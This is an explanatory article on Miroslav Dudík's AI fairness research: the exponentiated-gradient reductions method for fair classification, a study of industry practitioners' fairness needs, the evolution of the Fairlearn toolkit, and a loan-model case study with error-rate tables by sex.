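# Miroslav Dudík on AI fairness as a sociotechnical problem

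## Fair classification as an optimisation problem, 2017–2019

Miroslav Dudík is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, known in AI fairness research for an algorithm that trains classifiers under fairness constraints. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2007 and is now a senior principal researcher manager in Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. According to his Microsoft Research profile, he also co-created Maxent, a program biologists use to model where species live, and co-founded Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for assessing and improving the fairness of AI systems.

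Dudík, who nearly always writes about fairness with co-authors, holds that AI systems treat people unfairly for reasons that are partly social and partly technical, so no metric or algorithm can remove all the unfairness or guarantee a fair system. In his view, developers can still reduce the harm to particular groups of people. He set out the core of this position with Sarah Bird, Hanna Wallach and Kathleen Walker in Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020). Weerts, Dudík and colleagues restated it in *Fairlearn* (2023) and added that reducing harm sometimes means not deploying the system.

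Both documents call fairness a "sociotechnical" challenge, meaning that people, institutions and technology affect one another, so nobody can judge one part alone. For example, whether résumé-screening software shuts women out also depends on whom the industry hired before, who picked the training data and what recruiters do with the output.

Dudík's best-known fairness paper takes a definition of fairness, writes it as a formula, and finds the most accurate classifier that satisfies it. The paper came before his position that fairness is a sociotechnical problem, which it seems at first to contradict. The details of the method show fairly exactly what the mathematics does not cover.

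### Two criteria of group fairness

The method uses group fairness, an approach based on identifying which groups of people are at risk of harm. The attribute that defines the groups, such as sex or age, is called the sensitive feature. The 2018 paper uses "protected attribute", a term from anti-discrimination law. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the Fairlearn toolkit's current guide, avoids that term because the idea also covers groups the law doesn't list, such as non-native speakers of a language.

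Some notation helps. Each person in the data has features $X$, a sensitive feature $A$ and a true label $Y$, which is 1 or 0. A classifier $h$ takes $X$ and returns a prediction $h(X)$, also 1 or 0. Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=1) \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

Equalized odds makes the comparison separately among people with the same true label:

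$$P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

With $y=1$ this equalises true-positive rates, and with $y=0$ false-positive rates.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 60 from group a and 40 from group b, and a classifier chooses whom to interview. If it picks 30 from a and 20 from b, both groups have an interview rate of 50% and demographic parity holds. Now suppose that 36 of the 60 in a are qualified, and 16 of the 40 in b. The classifier picks 27 qualified and 3 unqualified people from a, and 12 qualified and 8 unqualified people from b. The true-positive rate is 75% in both groups, but the false-positive rate is 12.5% in a (3 of 24) and 33% in b (8 of 24), so equalized odds fails. Cutting the unqualified picks in b from 8 to 3 would satisfy equalized odds, but b's interview rate would drop to 37.5% and demographic parity would fail.

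A perfect classifier, which interviewed exactly the qualified people, would also violate demographic parity here, because it would interview 60% of one group and 40% of the other. This is one of two known flaws in the criterion. The other is that a classifier can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, provided it selects the same share of each. Equalized odds has neither flaw, but it depends much more on the label $Y$ being correct.

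Deleting the sensitive feature from the data does not ensure parity, because other features carry the same information. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of ZIP code, which correlates well with race in the United States.

### From constraints to a game

Alekh Agarwal, Alina Beygelzimer, Dudík, John Langford and Hanna Wallach set out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) to train a classifier that meets such a criterion with the least loss of accuracy. They had presented a preliminary version at a workshop in 2017. Earlier methods either worked with only one family of classifiers, often enforcing something weaker than the criterion, or served as wrappers around any classifier. Wrappers that altered the data beforehand often left considerable disparity, while those that altered the predictions afterwards needed the sensitive feature at the moment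 of decision. The 2018 method is also a wrapper, but is designed to avoid both drawbacks. It uses a "reduction", which turns an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones.

The first step is to write fairness as a set of linear constraints on conditional averages. Let $\mu_a(h)$ be the rate of positive predictions in group a and $\mu_*(h)$ the rate over everybody. Demographic parity becomes a pair of inequalities for each group:

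$$\mu_a(h) - \mu_*(h) \le c, \qquad \mu_*(h) - \mu_a(h) \le c.$$

Setting $c=0$ requires exact parity, while $c=0.02$ allows a gap of two percentage points. Equalized odds works the same way, with averages taken within each label. The condition defining each average must not depend on the classifier's predictions, which rules out criteria such as predictive parity. Predictive parity compares how often positive predictions are correct in each group, so who is included in the average depends on those predictions.

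The next step is to find a probability distribution $Q$ over classifiers instead of a single classifier. To make a prediction, the system draws one classifier from $Q$ and applies it. The mixture's error and group rates are weighted averages of those of its classifiers, which keeps the problem linear and can allow better trade-offs than any single classifier.

The constraints then turn into prices. If $v_k(Q)$ is the amount by which $Q$ overshoots constraint $k$ (negative when there is room to spare), the Lagrangian is

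$$L(Q,\lambda) = \text{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, v_k(Q), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is the penalty per unit of violation. One can read the formula as a game between two players. The first picks a mixture of classifiers to make $L$ small. The second, which Microsoft Research's *Machine Learning for fair decisions* (2018) calls the "fairness enforcer", sets the penalties to make $L$ large, subject to a cap $B$ on their total. At equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its choice, and the first player's mixture is the solution, up to an error that the cap introduces.

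The algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium by repeated play. It keeps a running score $\theta_k$ for each constraint, starting at zero, and sets the prices by

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_{j} e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The algorithm then trains the classifier that does best under those penalties, measures how much it violates each constraint $k$, and adds $\eta\, v_k$ to that constraint's score, where $v_k$ is the violation and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Each penalty depends exponentially on its score, so the penalty for a persistent violation grows quickly relative to the others, which is why the method is called "exponentiated gradient". The loop ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by departing from its average play so far. The output is an equal-weight mixture of all the classifiers trained.

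### One reweighting by hand

Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train the classifier that does best under those penalties. Take demographic parity again, with group a making up 60% of the data and group b 40%. Suppose the current classifier favours a, and the penalty on a's excess over the overall rate is 0.15.

One more positive prediction in group a raises a's rate, which adds 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 to the penalty. It also raises the overall rate, which narrows the gap and subtracts 0.15, for a net increase of 0.10. A positive prediction in group b raises only the overall rate, so it reduces the penalty by 0.15. These changes cancel out across the data, since 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.4 × 0.15.

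Before any adjustment, a mistake costs 1 and a correct prediction costs 0. Adding the adjustments to the cost of predicting 1 gives the figures below. Each example's weight is the difference between the cost of predicting 1 and the cost of predicting 0.

| Example | Cost of predicting 0 | Cost of predicting 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, positive | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Group a, negative | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
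| Group b, positive | 1 | −0.15 | 1.15 |
| Group b, negative | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Wrongly rejecting a positive example now counts more in b than in a, and wrongly accepting a negative one counts less. The learning algorithm receives only examples and weights, and doesn't need a definition of fairness or any indication of which feature is sensitive.

The reduction is usually described as reweighting, but it can also relabel examples when the penalty is high. If the penalty for accepting an example from group a rose to 1.20, rejecting a positive example from that group would incur a loss of 1 and accepting it a loss of 1.20. The reduction would then pass that example to the learner as a negative with weight 0.20.

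### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned mixture is nearly as accurate as the most accurate mixture that meets the constraints on the whole population, and that it meets those constraints to within optimisation error and sampling error. Running more rounds can reduce the optimisation error, which comes from stopping the game early and capping the penalties for violating the constraints, but not the sampling error, which comes from using a finite data set.

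For a typical family of classifiers, the sampling error in a group's constraint falls with the square root of the number of examples from that group. The margin of error for a group with 400 examples is therefore about ten times as wide as for one with 40,000. This is a problem because the smaller group is often the one the constraint is meant to protect.

The bounds are loose worst-case bounds. For two groups, $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the formula for demographic parity allows about 26 million rounds of training, and guarantees only that the violation on the training data stays within about ten percentage points of the permitted gap. Training takes far fewer rounds in practice. The Microsoft Research post, by Dudík, Langford, Wallach and Agarwal, reports about five, and the Microsoft white paper gives 10 to 20. The post also states that the result is the most accurate fair rule only if the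 learning algorithm minimises error on the reweighted data. Logistic regression, a common choice, minimises a smooth approximation of that error.

A mixture of classifiers also has a practical drawback. Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, a guide to the toolkit's algorithms, warns that a randomised predictor can give different outputs on identical data, so an applicant could be accepted one day and rejected the next on the same application.

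For people who find that unacceptable, the 2018 paper offers grid search, which involves trying a range of weights on the fairness constraints, training a single classifier at each, and keeping the one with the preferred balance of error and disparity. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over only one number, because the adjustment for one group determines the adjustment for the other. Equalized odds requires two. With four groups, the search covers three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Dudík and his co-authors thought would take too much computation.

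### The experiments of 2018

Dudík and his co-authors tested the exponentiated-gradient method on four data sets that were already standard in the field. The first task was to predict which of 48,842 American adults earned more than 50,000 dollars, with gender as the sensitive feature. The second was to predict which of 7,918 criminal defendants would reoffend, with race as the sensitive feature, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had assembled on a risk-scoring tool named COMPAS. The other two were to predict which of 20,649 law students would pass the bar exam, with race as the sensitive feature, and which of 60,420 people in a Dutch census held a prestigious occupation, with gender as the sensitive feature. They also ran the income task with gender and race combined, which made four groups.

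The underlying learners were logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The three fairness baselines were post-processing, which adjusts a finished classifier's output group by group; an older form of reweighting, which fixes the weights once, before training; and relabelling, which flips the labels of borderline examples. The authors trained on three quarters of each data set and measured error and disparity on the rest.

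On these tests the new method generally matched or beat the others. Another method often beat relabelling on both accuracy and disparity. The older reweighting method was efficient but often left substantial disparity. Post-processing reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more error than the new method at the same level. Nearly every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the main exception was on the Dutch census data.

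Post-processing needs the sensitive feature at prediction time, so to keep the comparison fair, every method was given that feature at both training and prediction. One advantage of the reductions approach is that it can work without the feature once the model is in use, but these experiments do not measure how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

In the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but came very close to the main method, exponentiated gradient, on the test data. A later benchmark, *Where to Intervene* (2026), found grid search almost indistinguishable from no mitigation, while exponentiated gradient modestly improved fairness and kept most of the models' usefulness. That benchmark used synthetic data generated under differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary data.

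### From yes-or-no decisions to scores

Many institutions want a score, such as a risk of default or an expected grade, for a person to weigh, rather than a yes-or-no prediction. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extended the approach to such scores. Its version of demographic parity requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group, so that any cutoff an official later picks selects the groups at equal rates. This imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each possible cutoff. The paper uses a finite grid of cutoffs instead, 40 in its experiments, which reduces the task to the earlier kind of problem.

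The paper's other criterion is bounded group loss. It sets a ceiling $\zeta$ on the average prediction error, or loss, in each group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(Y, f(X)) \mid A=a\,] \le \zeta \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $f(X)$ is the score and $\ell$ measures how far it falls from the truth. Say a speech recogniser has an average loss of 0.05 for one group of speakers and 0.15 for another. A rule demanding equal losses would accept a system that made the first group's service as bad as the second's. A ceiling of 0.10 would not, since the only way to meet it is to improve the second group's service. If no available model gets under the ceiling, the algorithm reports that the problem has no solution, and the authors take this as a sign to collect more data on that group or find more informative features.

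Fairlearn now links the criteria to kinds of harm. Demographic parity addresses allocation harms, which arise when a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information. Bounded group loss mainly addresses quality-of-service harms, which arise when a system works less well for some people than for others. Equalized odds can help diagnose either kind.

The 2019 experiments tested only the parity criterion, so bounded group loss had only theoretical support. On three data sets (incomes, law-school grades and crime rates in American communities), the method cut disparity substantially without much loss of accuracy, though reducing disparity lowered accuracy more on the crime data. It outperformed an older technique that removes only correlation with the sensitive feature. On the full income data, the 2018 classification method did slightly better, which Dudík and his co-authors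 attributed to shortcuts in the 2019 algorithm.

### What the method takes as given

The method relies on several decisions that other people have already made, starting with the labels. In the Microsoft Research post's example, a classifier learns whom to interview from a firm's previous decisions, which may have been biased. If recruiters passed over qualified women, those women are labelled 0 in the data, and equalized odds will equalise error rates measured against labels that contain the recruiters' mistakes. Demographic parity doesn't use the label in its constraint, but the method still measures accuracy against it.

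The groups are also an input. When Agarwal and colleagues added race to gender in the income data for their 2018 experiments, they sorted everyone into white and non-white, and a constraint on "non-white" cannot capture a disparity between two groups within that category. Someone also has to choose the fairness criterion. The interview example above shows that two reasonable criteria can conflict, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that their guarantees become vacuous when a user imposes contradictory definitions. They left open how to handle trade-offs among several definitions and how to train a classifier when the sensitive feature is missing. The method needs that feature for every training example, even if the finished classifier never uses it.

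Dudík and his co-authors said some of this at the time. At the end of their July 2018 post, they acknowledged that a quantitative definition of fairness might not be enough to counter historical bias. Developers might have to collect more data and monitor the effects of decisions over time, or keep machine learning out of some domains. The 2019 paper includes a short paragraph of usage guidelines, which also tells users to consider the societal context and acknowledges that the best intervention may involve no technology.

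## What product teams told the researchers, 2018–2019

In December 2018, five months after presenting the algorithm, Dudík and Hanna Wallach posted *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, a study of what people who build commercial AI products need to make those products fairer. They wrote it with Kenneth Holstein, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hal Daumé III. The team interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were (Holstein et al., 2019).

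The 2018 algorithm starts with a fixed set of training data, a list of groups to compare, and a record of each person's group. Many of the teams lacked at least one of these, and some of their fixes had little to do with training a classifier.

### Who took part

The first six interviews were half-hour calls with product managers at one large technology company, as Holstein, Wallach and colleagues explained in *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice* (2019), a conference tutorial that Dudík co-organised. The other 29 interviews ran for 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers went through each stage of building a product and asked when the team had run into a fairness problem. They then told people to imagine a "magical oracle" that could have answered any question at that moment, so that people wouldn't limit their requests to help they believed already existed.

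The researchers struggled to find volunteers. They approached teams whose products had already received bad press for bias, emailed contacts at more than 30 companies, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on. Many people declined. Some feared that their company's name would leak to the press, others feared that they would give away trade secrets, and a few distrusted researchers who had benefited from criticising products from outside. The researchers distributed the survey in much the same way, and also through social media and online forums. Of the 287 people who started it, they analysed responses from the 267 who completed at least one section beyond the demographic questions.

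Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that this method may have attracted unusually motivated people, and they interpret the results as showing obstacles that practitioners meet even when they want to improve fairness. That seems right, but it doesn't make the percentages good estimates for the industry, since a team that has been in the news for bias is more likely than most to have found bias. Still, not all the survey respondents worked in motivated teams. While 21% said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", 36% said "not at all".

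### Data before algorithms

Most interviewees said their teams looked to the data first, whereas research on fair machine learning had mostly treated the training data as given and worked on the algorithm. In the survey, 21% of respondents (about 56 people) said their teams had tried to fix a fairness issue in a product. Of those, 73% (about 41) had collected more training data, the most common strategy. The group is small, and the figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked.

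An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring said that to score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, and the team's data contained very few. The team could not find more without paying people to score all the essays. A reweighting algorithm can give more weight to the few existing examples but cannot add new ones.

The same team also doubted its training labels, which were scores given by hired human markers. It suspected that irrelevant features of an essay influenced the markers. The engineer wanted to test this by slipping in artificial essays, rewritten in the style of another group but with the same content, to see whether the scores changed. If they did, a model that matched the markers perfectly would reproduce their bias.

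A product manager for one image-captioning system said collecting data was usually the team's first step, but a developer on a different captioning system called it a last resort because of the cost. Teams mostly guessed how much data they needed. The product manager called this "hope and trial and error", and a colleague said the guesses were often wrong and it could take two weeks to find out. Another interviewee was uneasy about singling people out for data collection because of who they are, even if they would benefit.

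### Unknown groups and missing records

A team has to identify which groups to compare before it can measure a disparity. A technical director told the researchers that people start with ethnicity and gender, but that the right groups depend on the problem. For software that grades writing, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. Of the respondents who were asked (80% of the sample), 62% said that help identifying relevant groups would be at least "very" useful.

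Even when a team knows that its product serves a group badly, it may struggle to fix the problem. Customers of one captioning system complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. A developer on the team said that adding pictures was harder than it sounded because nobody there knew what the missing celebrities looked like. The developer could spot a wrong picture of Beyoncé but not of a Taiwanese star.

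Teams often learned about problems from the public. In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their team often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite user studies. One software engineer said you find out when "someone raises hell online". Nearly two thirds of the sample answered a question about whether their team had ever found a possible fairness issue, and 49% of them said yes. Of those who said no, 80% suspected they might have missed some issues.

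Other teams knew which groups they wanted to compare but not who belonged to them. Companies that sell software to American schools, for instance, typically cannot collect pupils' demographic details because of school or district policies and the federal law on student records. Of the 69% of respondents who were asked (about 184 people), 70% (about 129) said that tools for auditing fairness without individual demographics would be at least "very" useful. The reductions approach does not meet this need, because it cannot train a model without individual demographic data.

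Some teams tried to work around missing demographic data. A data scientist in automated hiring described a tool called the "SETHtimator", short for sex and ethnicity estimator, which based its guesses on people's names and IP addresses. It was buggy, and the team decided against using it. Interviewees worried that such guesses would introduce their own biases, so the tool would also need auditing. School-level statistics are less intrusive but can mislead. One interviewee pointed out that a team might know a school's demographics but not that only its gifted or only its remedial pupils used the product.

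### Repairs outside the classifier

One captioning team found that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses. A developer credited the discovery to a carefully built test set. The team traced the error to imbalances in the training data and resolved it by replacing both "nurse" and "doctor" with "healthcare professional".

The new label avoids the mistake by being less specific, which makes it less useful to a user who wants to know who is in the picture. The reductions approach could not have found this fix because it searches for the best classifier for a given set of labels, and the team changed the labels.

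A web-search team had less success. It experimented with ways to change the image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men. In user studies, many people thought it was unethical for the company to be "manipulating" the results. According to the product manager, users saw image search as an objective window on society. The manager thought there was a strong argument for showing as many different types of image as possible.

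The change may have been right even though users objected to it. They were judging the results as searchers, while the harm falls on the people the results leave out. But the team could not have settled the matter by choosing a better fairness metric, because the disagreement was about what a search engine is for.

Several interviewees said their teams had searched the research literature for fairness metrics and often found none that suited their product. In the tutorial, Holstein and colleagues blamed the field's focus on classification tasks such as granting bail or hiring, when companies also build chatbots, search engines and tutoring software. Only 26% of survey respondents (about 69 people) were asked about fairness metrics, and 23% of those (roughly 16 people) said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had any. One developer also described changes that improved the metrics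 but annoyed users, who noticed that the system had become worse for their particular purpose.

Holstein and colleagues concluded that bias and unfairness are "fundamentally sociotechnical problems" and that technical research must go together with better organisational processes, policies and education. They still saw a role for tools, and most of the paper is about ones that practitioners wanted, including tools to guide data collection, help design test sets, find more examples of a reported problem and predict the side effects of a fix.

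The study's five authors organised the tutorial with three researchers from Spotify. Henriette Cramer of Spotify put the point more bluntly in the introduction, with a slide that reads "You don't model your way to a fair world". The tutorial divides the development of a system into seven stages, from defining the task to handling feedback after deployment. It lists putting fairness into a model's objective, which is roughly what the 2018 algorithm does, as something to consider at one of these stages.

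### Fairlearn's change of purpose

Fairlearn began as the code for the 2018 paper. Dudík started it that year as a Python package with one mitigation algorithm for yes-or-no classifiers, according to Fairlearn's *About Us*. Researchers received the paper and package well, so Dudík, Wallach and their collaborators tried to take the work into industry.

The researchers found that practitioners typically had more fundamental fairness issues to address before they could use a specific algorithm. Bird, Dudík, Wallach and Walker wrote in the May 2020 white paper that mitigating unfairness in binary classification was "a relatively rare use case". Many products predicted a quantity or ranked a list instead. Practitioners commonly needed a way to assess fairness, and guides to metrics and algorithms for their own field. The white paper contains no figures on how rare the use case was, so "relatively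 rare" is the developers' own impression.

The software's release history fits their account. Up to version 0.2, released in June 2018, the package contained only the exponentiated-gradient method. No new version appeared for the next sixteen months, according to release dates on piwheels, an archive of Python packages. Then, in November 2019, version 0.3 added grid search, a post-processing method and grouped metrics, according to Fairlearn's migration notes. Grouped metrics calculate a measure such as accuracy separately for each group, so a team can look for a disparity without committing to any method of removing it. A dashboard for exploring such comparisons was available by version 0.4.0, a month later. By then, many contributors from Microsoft Research and Azure ML, the company's machine-learning service, had joined the project.

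The interview study, which appeared in the middle of the sixteen-month gap, may have prompted the change. Dudík and Wallach worked on both the study and the white paper, and the complaints about classification are much the same in both, but the white paper doesn't name the study as its source.

If the study did guide the redesign, the developers acted on only part of what practitioners had asked for. Grouped metrics help a team with auditing only if it knows who belongs to which group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists Fairlearn among six toolkits, including ones from IBM, Google and LinkedIn, whose fairness methods all require demographic data. Measuring a disparity also doesn't give the essay-scoring team its missing essays, though it might show the team which ones to look for.

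### Reported needs and later evidence

The 2018 study records what practitioners said they needed. It did not test whether any tool or extra data reduced harm. It covers only the people who build AI systems, so the people those systems affect appear second-hand, through a team's user studies or customers' complaints.

The usefulness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers based the survey's answer options on themes from the interviews, then asked people to rate tools that mostly did not exist. Respondents can easily call a hypothetical tool "very useful". Every such rating in the paper falls between 52% and 71%, too close together to show much about which need is most pressing.

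Marie Oldfield, a researcher at the London School of Economics, later put the same survey questions to a new group of practitioners. Oldfield (2023) reported in *Technical challenges and perception* that 45% prioritised fairness in their work, compared with 21% in 2018, though many of the earlier difficulties remained. Only about 11% wanted a tool to predict the side effects of a fix, down from 71%.

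Oldfield's survey cannot show whether practice had improved, even though both changes look large. Oldfield advertised it to more than 2,000 people and received 21 replies, so a single respondent could move a result by about five percentage points. Half the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas the original sample leaned towards very large firms. Oldfield also ran no statistical tests.

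There is better evidence in a review of 161 studies of practitioners, by a group that includes Holstein, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found that many participants in the early studies had never tested a system for fairness. In studies published after 2023, many described established procedures for doing so, and more were using open-source toolkits. (The review also cites Oldfield's survey as a sign of growing awareness, without mentioning its size.)

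Other complaints from 2018 had hardly changed. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners still said that fairness toolkits focused on a model's predictions and offered little help with earlier stages, such as exploring the data. Most of the studies dealt with predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

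The review excluded papers that evaluate a tool without involving practitioners, so it does not cover all the evidence on whether fairness methods work. Of the studies it included, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers still learn about fairness work inside companies mainly from what practitioners tell them.

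## The position stated and tried on a loan model, 2020

In May 2020 Bird, Dudík, Wallach and Walker set out the reasoning behind Fairlearn in the toolkit's white paper. Four months later, in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried the toolkit on a model for deciding loan applications. The team came from Microsoft and the accounting and consulting firm EY. They reported the error rates for men and women before and after mitigation, so readers can check what happened to borrowers as the fairness metric improved.

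### From causes to harms

Bird and colleagues begin with the causes of unfairness. Some systems treat people unfairly because the training data reflect prejudice in society, or because the developers built their own assumptions into the product. Others have too few examples of some group, or an interface that ignores that group's needs. These causes overlap and make each other worse, so it can be hard to tell which one made a system unfair. For example, if a firm has hired few women, its records contain too little data about women, which is a technical problem with a social cause.

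The white paper therefore defines unfairness by its effects on people, using the term "fairness-related harms" for negative effects on groups, whatever the cause. Fairlearn's user guide from the same year also does not require intent, so a system can be unfair even if nobody involved was prejudiced. The guide avoids the words "bias" and "debiasing" when describing the software because the definition does not depend on a particular cause.

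This is a sensible way to decide whether a system has a problem, but the cause matters again when a team has to fix it. According to Fairlearn's FAQ, "better data" means something different for each cause. A company that trained its résumé screener on too few women's records might need more of them, but if its managers rated women unfairly, the screener would need to predict something other than those ratings.

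Bird and colleagues conclude from the number of causes that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. This doesn't quite follow, since a problem with many causes can still have a solution. They support the conclusion better elsewhere in the white paper, where they say that no single definition of fairness suits every system. The loan paper adds that the definitions often conflict. Some causes also lie outside the software, where developers have little control over them.

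The remaining aim is to reduce harm as much as possible and be open about the priorities behind each trade-off. Bird and colleagues write that software can help if it is "precise and targeted", belongs to a wider strategy that considers the social setting, and comes with other resources. Banks already have some of that wider structure. Dudík and colleagues describe validators and independent auditors who challenge a model, managers who must approve it, and regulators who can fine the bank.

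### Five kinds of harm

The white paper gives an example of each of five kinds of harm:

| Harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Allocation | A résumé screener learns from the résumés of current tech workers, few of them women, and keeps women from getting jobs. |
| Quality of service | A face recognition system often fails for people with particular skin tones. |
| Stereotyping | A translation system turns the Turkish "O bir hemşire", which does not specify gender, into "She is a nurse". |
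| Denigration | A chatbot learns hate speech from malicious users and repeats it. |
| Over- or underrepresentation | An image search for "chief executive officer" returns mostly men. |

One system can cause several of these harms. Bird and colleagues add that even mild ones can become a heavy burden when they accumulate.

Fairlearn's metrics and algorithms deal with allocation and quality-of-service harms. They can reduce the other three harms only indirectly, when those arise from one of these two, and they do not cover broader questions such as due process. Fairlearn's current guide says the package suits these two harms best because they are the "easiest to measure". A team can count rejected applicants or failed face matches and compare the totals by group. It has much less to count in the Turkish translation example, because the stereotype can affect women who never use the program.

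Fairlearn's coverage therefore reflects which harms are practical to measure, and the harms it leaves out may be just as serious. In their 2021 webinar, *Fairness-related harms in AI systems*, Wallach and Dudík kept to the same two types of harm when they explained assessment and mitigation.

### Choosing a metric for a harm

Knowing the type of harm narrows the choice of metric, but a team also has to decide how far it trusts its data. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* recommends demographic parity for allocation harms if the data misrepresent people, as when a firm's records undervalue qualified women. It also recommends it if the data are accurate but describe something unjust, such as high recorded crime in an area that the police patrol too heavily. If neither applies, equal selection rates may not be a meaningful measure of fairness.

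Equalized odds can reveal either kind of harm. It suits cases where the team trusts the historical record and considers false positives and false negatives about equally serious. Equal opportunity is a looser criterion that compares only true-positive rates. It suits cases where wrongly selecting someone does much less harm than wrongly passing someone over.

For quality-of-service harms, Dudík and colleagues suggest accuracy-based metrics in products where more accurate predictions mean a better experience, such as spam filters. A team can require equal accuracy for every group or use bounded group loss to set a minimum for each group.

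The level at which a team compares groups can also change the result. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to its graduate programmes. Yet only four of its 85 departments showed a bias against women, who tended to apply to the more competitive departments. A demographic parity check on the whole university would have suggested a problem that was mostly absent within individual departments.

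### The loan data and the cost of a mistake

The loan study used more than 300,000 applications, each with 121 features and a record of whether the applicant defaulted. About 8% did. Dudík and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees on 70% of the data and kept the rest for testing. The model did not use sex as an input. It estimated each applicant's probability of default, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on payments during the coming year.

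The system rejected everyone whose estimated probability was above a cutoff and approved everyone else. Real lenders apply further rules before approving a loan, but the authors assumed for simplicity that every applicant met them. A rejected applicant can ask for a manual review, which is rare, or apply again.

In this study a "positive" prediction is a predicted default, which is bad for the applicant. A false positive means the lender rejects someone who would have repaid. The lender loses profit and the applicant loses the loan. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a later tutorial based on the study, points out that the applicant may also lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. A false negative means the lender approves someone who then defaults. The lender loses money, and the borrower may face a lower credit score, debt collectors or bankruptcy.

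The authors assumed that a false negative costs the lender 11.5 times as much as a false positive. They thought this was realistic, and it also simplified the arithmetic. People who repay outnumber people who default by 92 to 8, which is also 11.5 to 1. If a false positive costs 1, the average cost per application is

$$0.92 \times \text{FPR} \times 1 + 0.08 \times \text{FNR} \times 11.5 = 0.92\,(\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}),$$

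where FPR is the share of people who would repay that the system rejects, and FNR is the share of people who would default that it approves. Rescaling gives the measure the authors used:

$$\text{weighted error} = 0.5 \times \text{FPR} + 0.5 \times \text{FNR}.$$

To measure fairness, they calculated the gap between men and women in each of the two rates and took the larger gap, called the equalized odds difference. Neither this measure nor the weighted error is enough alone. A lender that rejected everyone would treat both sexes identically and so have an equalized odds difference of zero, but its weighted error would be 0.50.

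### Error rates before and after mitigation

Dudík and colleagues first chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted error. They then tried two of Fairlearn's mitigation methods, with these results on the test data:

| Model | FPR, women | FPR, men | FNR, women | FNR, men | Equalized odds difference | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
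| Separate cutoffs | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Grid search | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The initial model rejected 35% of the men who would have repaid and 27% of the women who would have. It also approved a larger share of the women who would default than of the men who would. In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models*, EY's summary of the work, Shahsavarifar explains that other features acted as proxies for sex. That doesn't make the features illegitimate, since men and women may differ in things that matter for repayment, such as existing debts.

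Dudík and colleagues misread one of their own figures when they say that women are "more likely to default when given a loan". The 0.37 is the share of defaulting women whom the model approved. Their claim is about the share of approved women who defaulted, which also depends on how many women default overall. The paper gives no default rates by sex. If the rate were 8% for both, about 4% of approved applicants of either sex would default. If women defaulted less often than men, approved women could be safer borrowers than approved men.

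Moving the single cutoff could not fix the disparity, since halving the equalized odds difference to 0.04 that way raised the weighted error to 0.40. Separate cutoffs for men and women worked much better, but the lender would then have to use each applicant's sex in the decision. The error rates imply that women faced the stricter cutoff, so the system would reject some women while approving men with the same estimated risk.

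Dudík and colleagues considered this illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law that bars lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. In 2020, they read the accompanying rules as making a narrow exception for cutoffs that differ by age, but none for cutoffs that differ by sex.

Grid search avoided that problem because it used sex only during training. The finished models could change the gap only through other features associated with sex, and associations of this kind had produced the gap.

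The authors reported the grid-search model with the smallest equalized odds difference, 0.01. The margin of error was 0.021, so the real difference could be about three percentage points. They mention no separate data for choosing among the models. If they used the test data for that, the reported difference is probably a little too low, because the model that scores best in such a search usually does so partly by luck.

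Microsoft had reported an even larger improvement from an EY pilot earlier in 2020. In a model trained on mortgage data, EY reduced the gap between men and women in positive loan decisions from 15.3 percentage points to 0.43. Those figures are differences in approval rates, regardless of who would have repaid, so they are not comparable with the September results.

### The effect on women who would have repaid

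The table shows that women who would have repaid did worse after mitigation. Grid search raised their rejection rate from 27% to 32%, far more than the margin of error of 0.4 percentage points on each figure. The rate for men who would have repaid fell only from 35% to 33%. Across both sexes, the system now rejected 32% of people who would have repaid, up from 30%.

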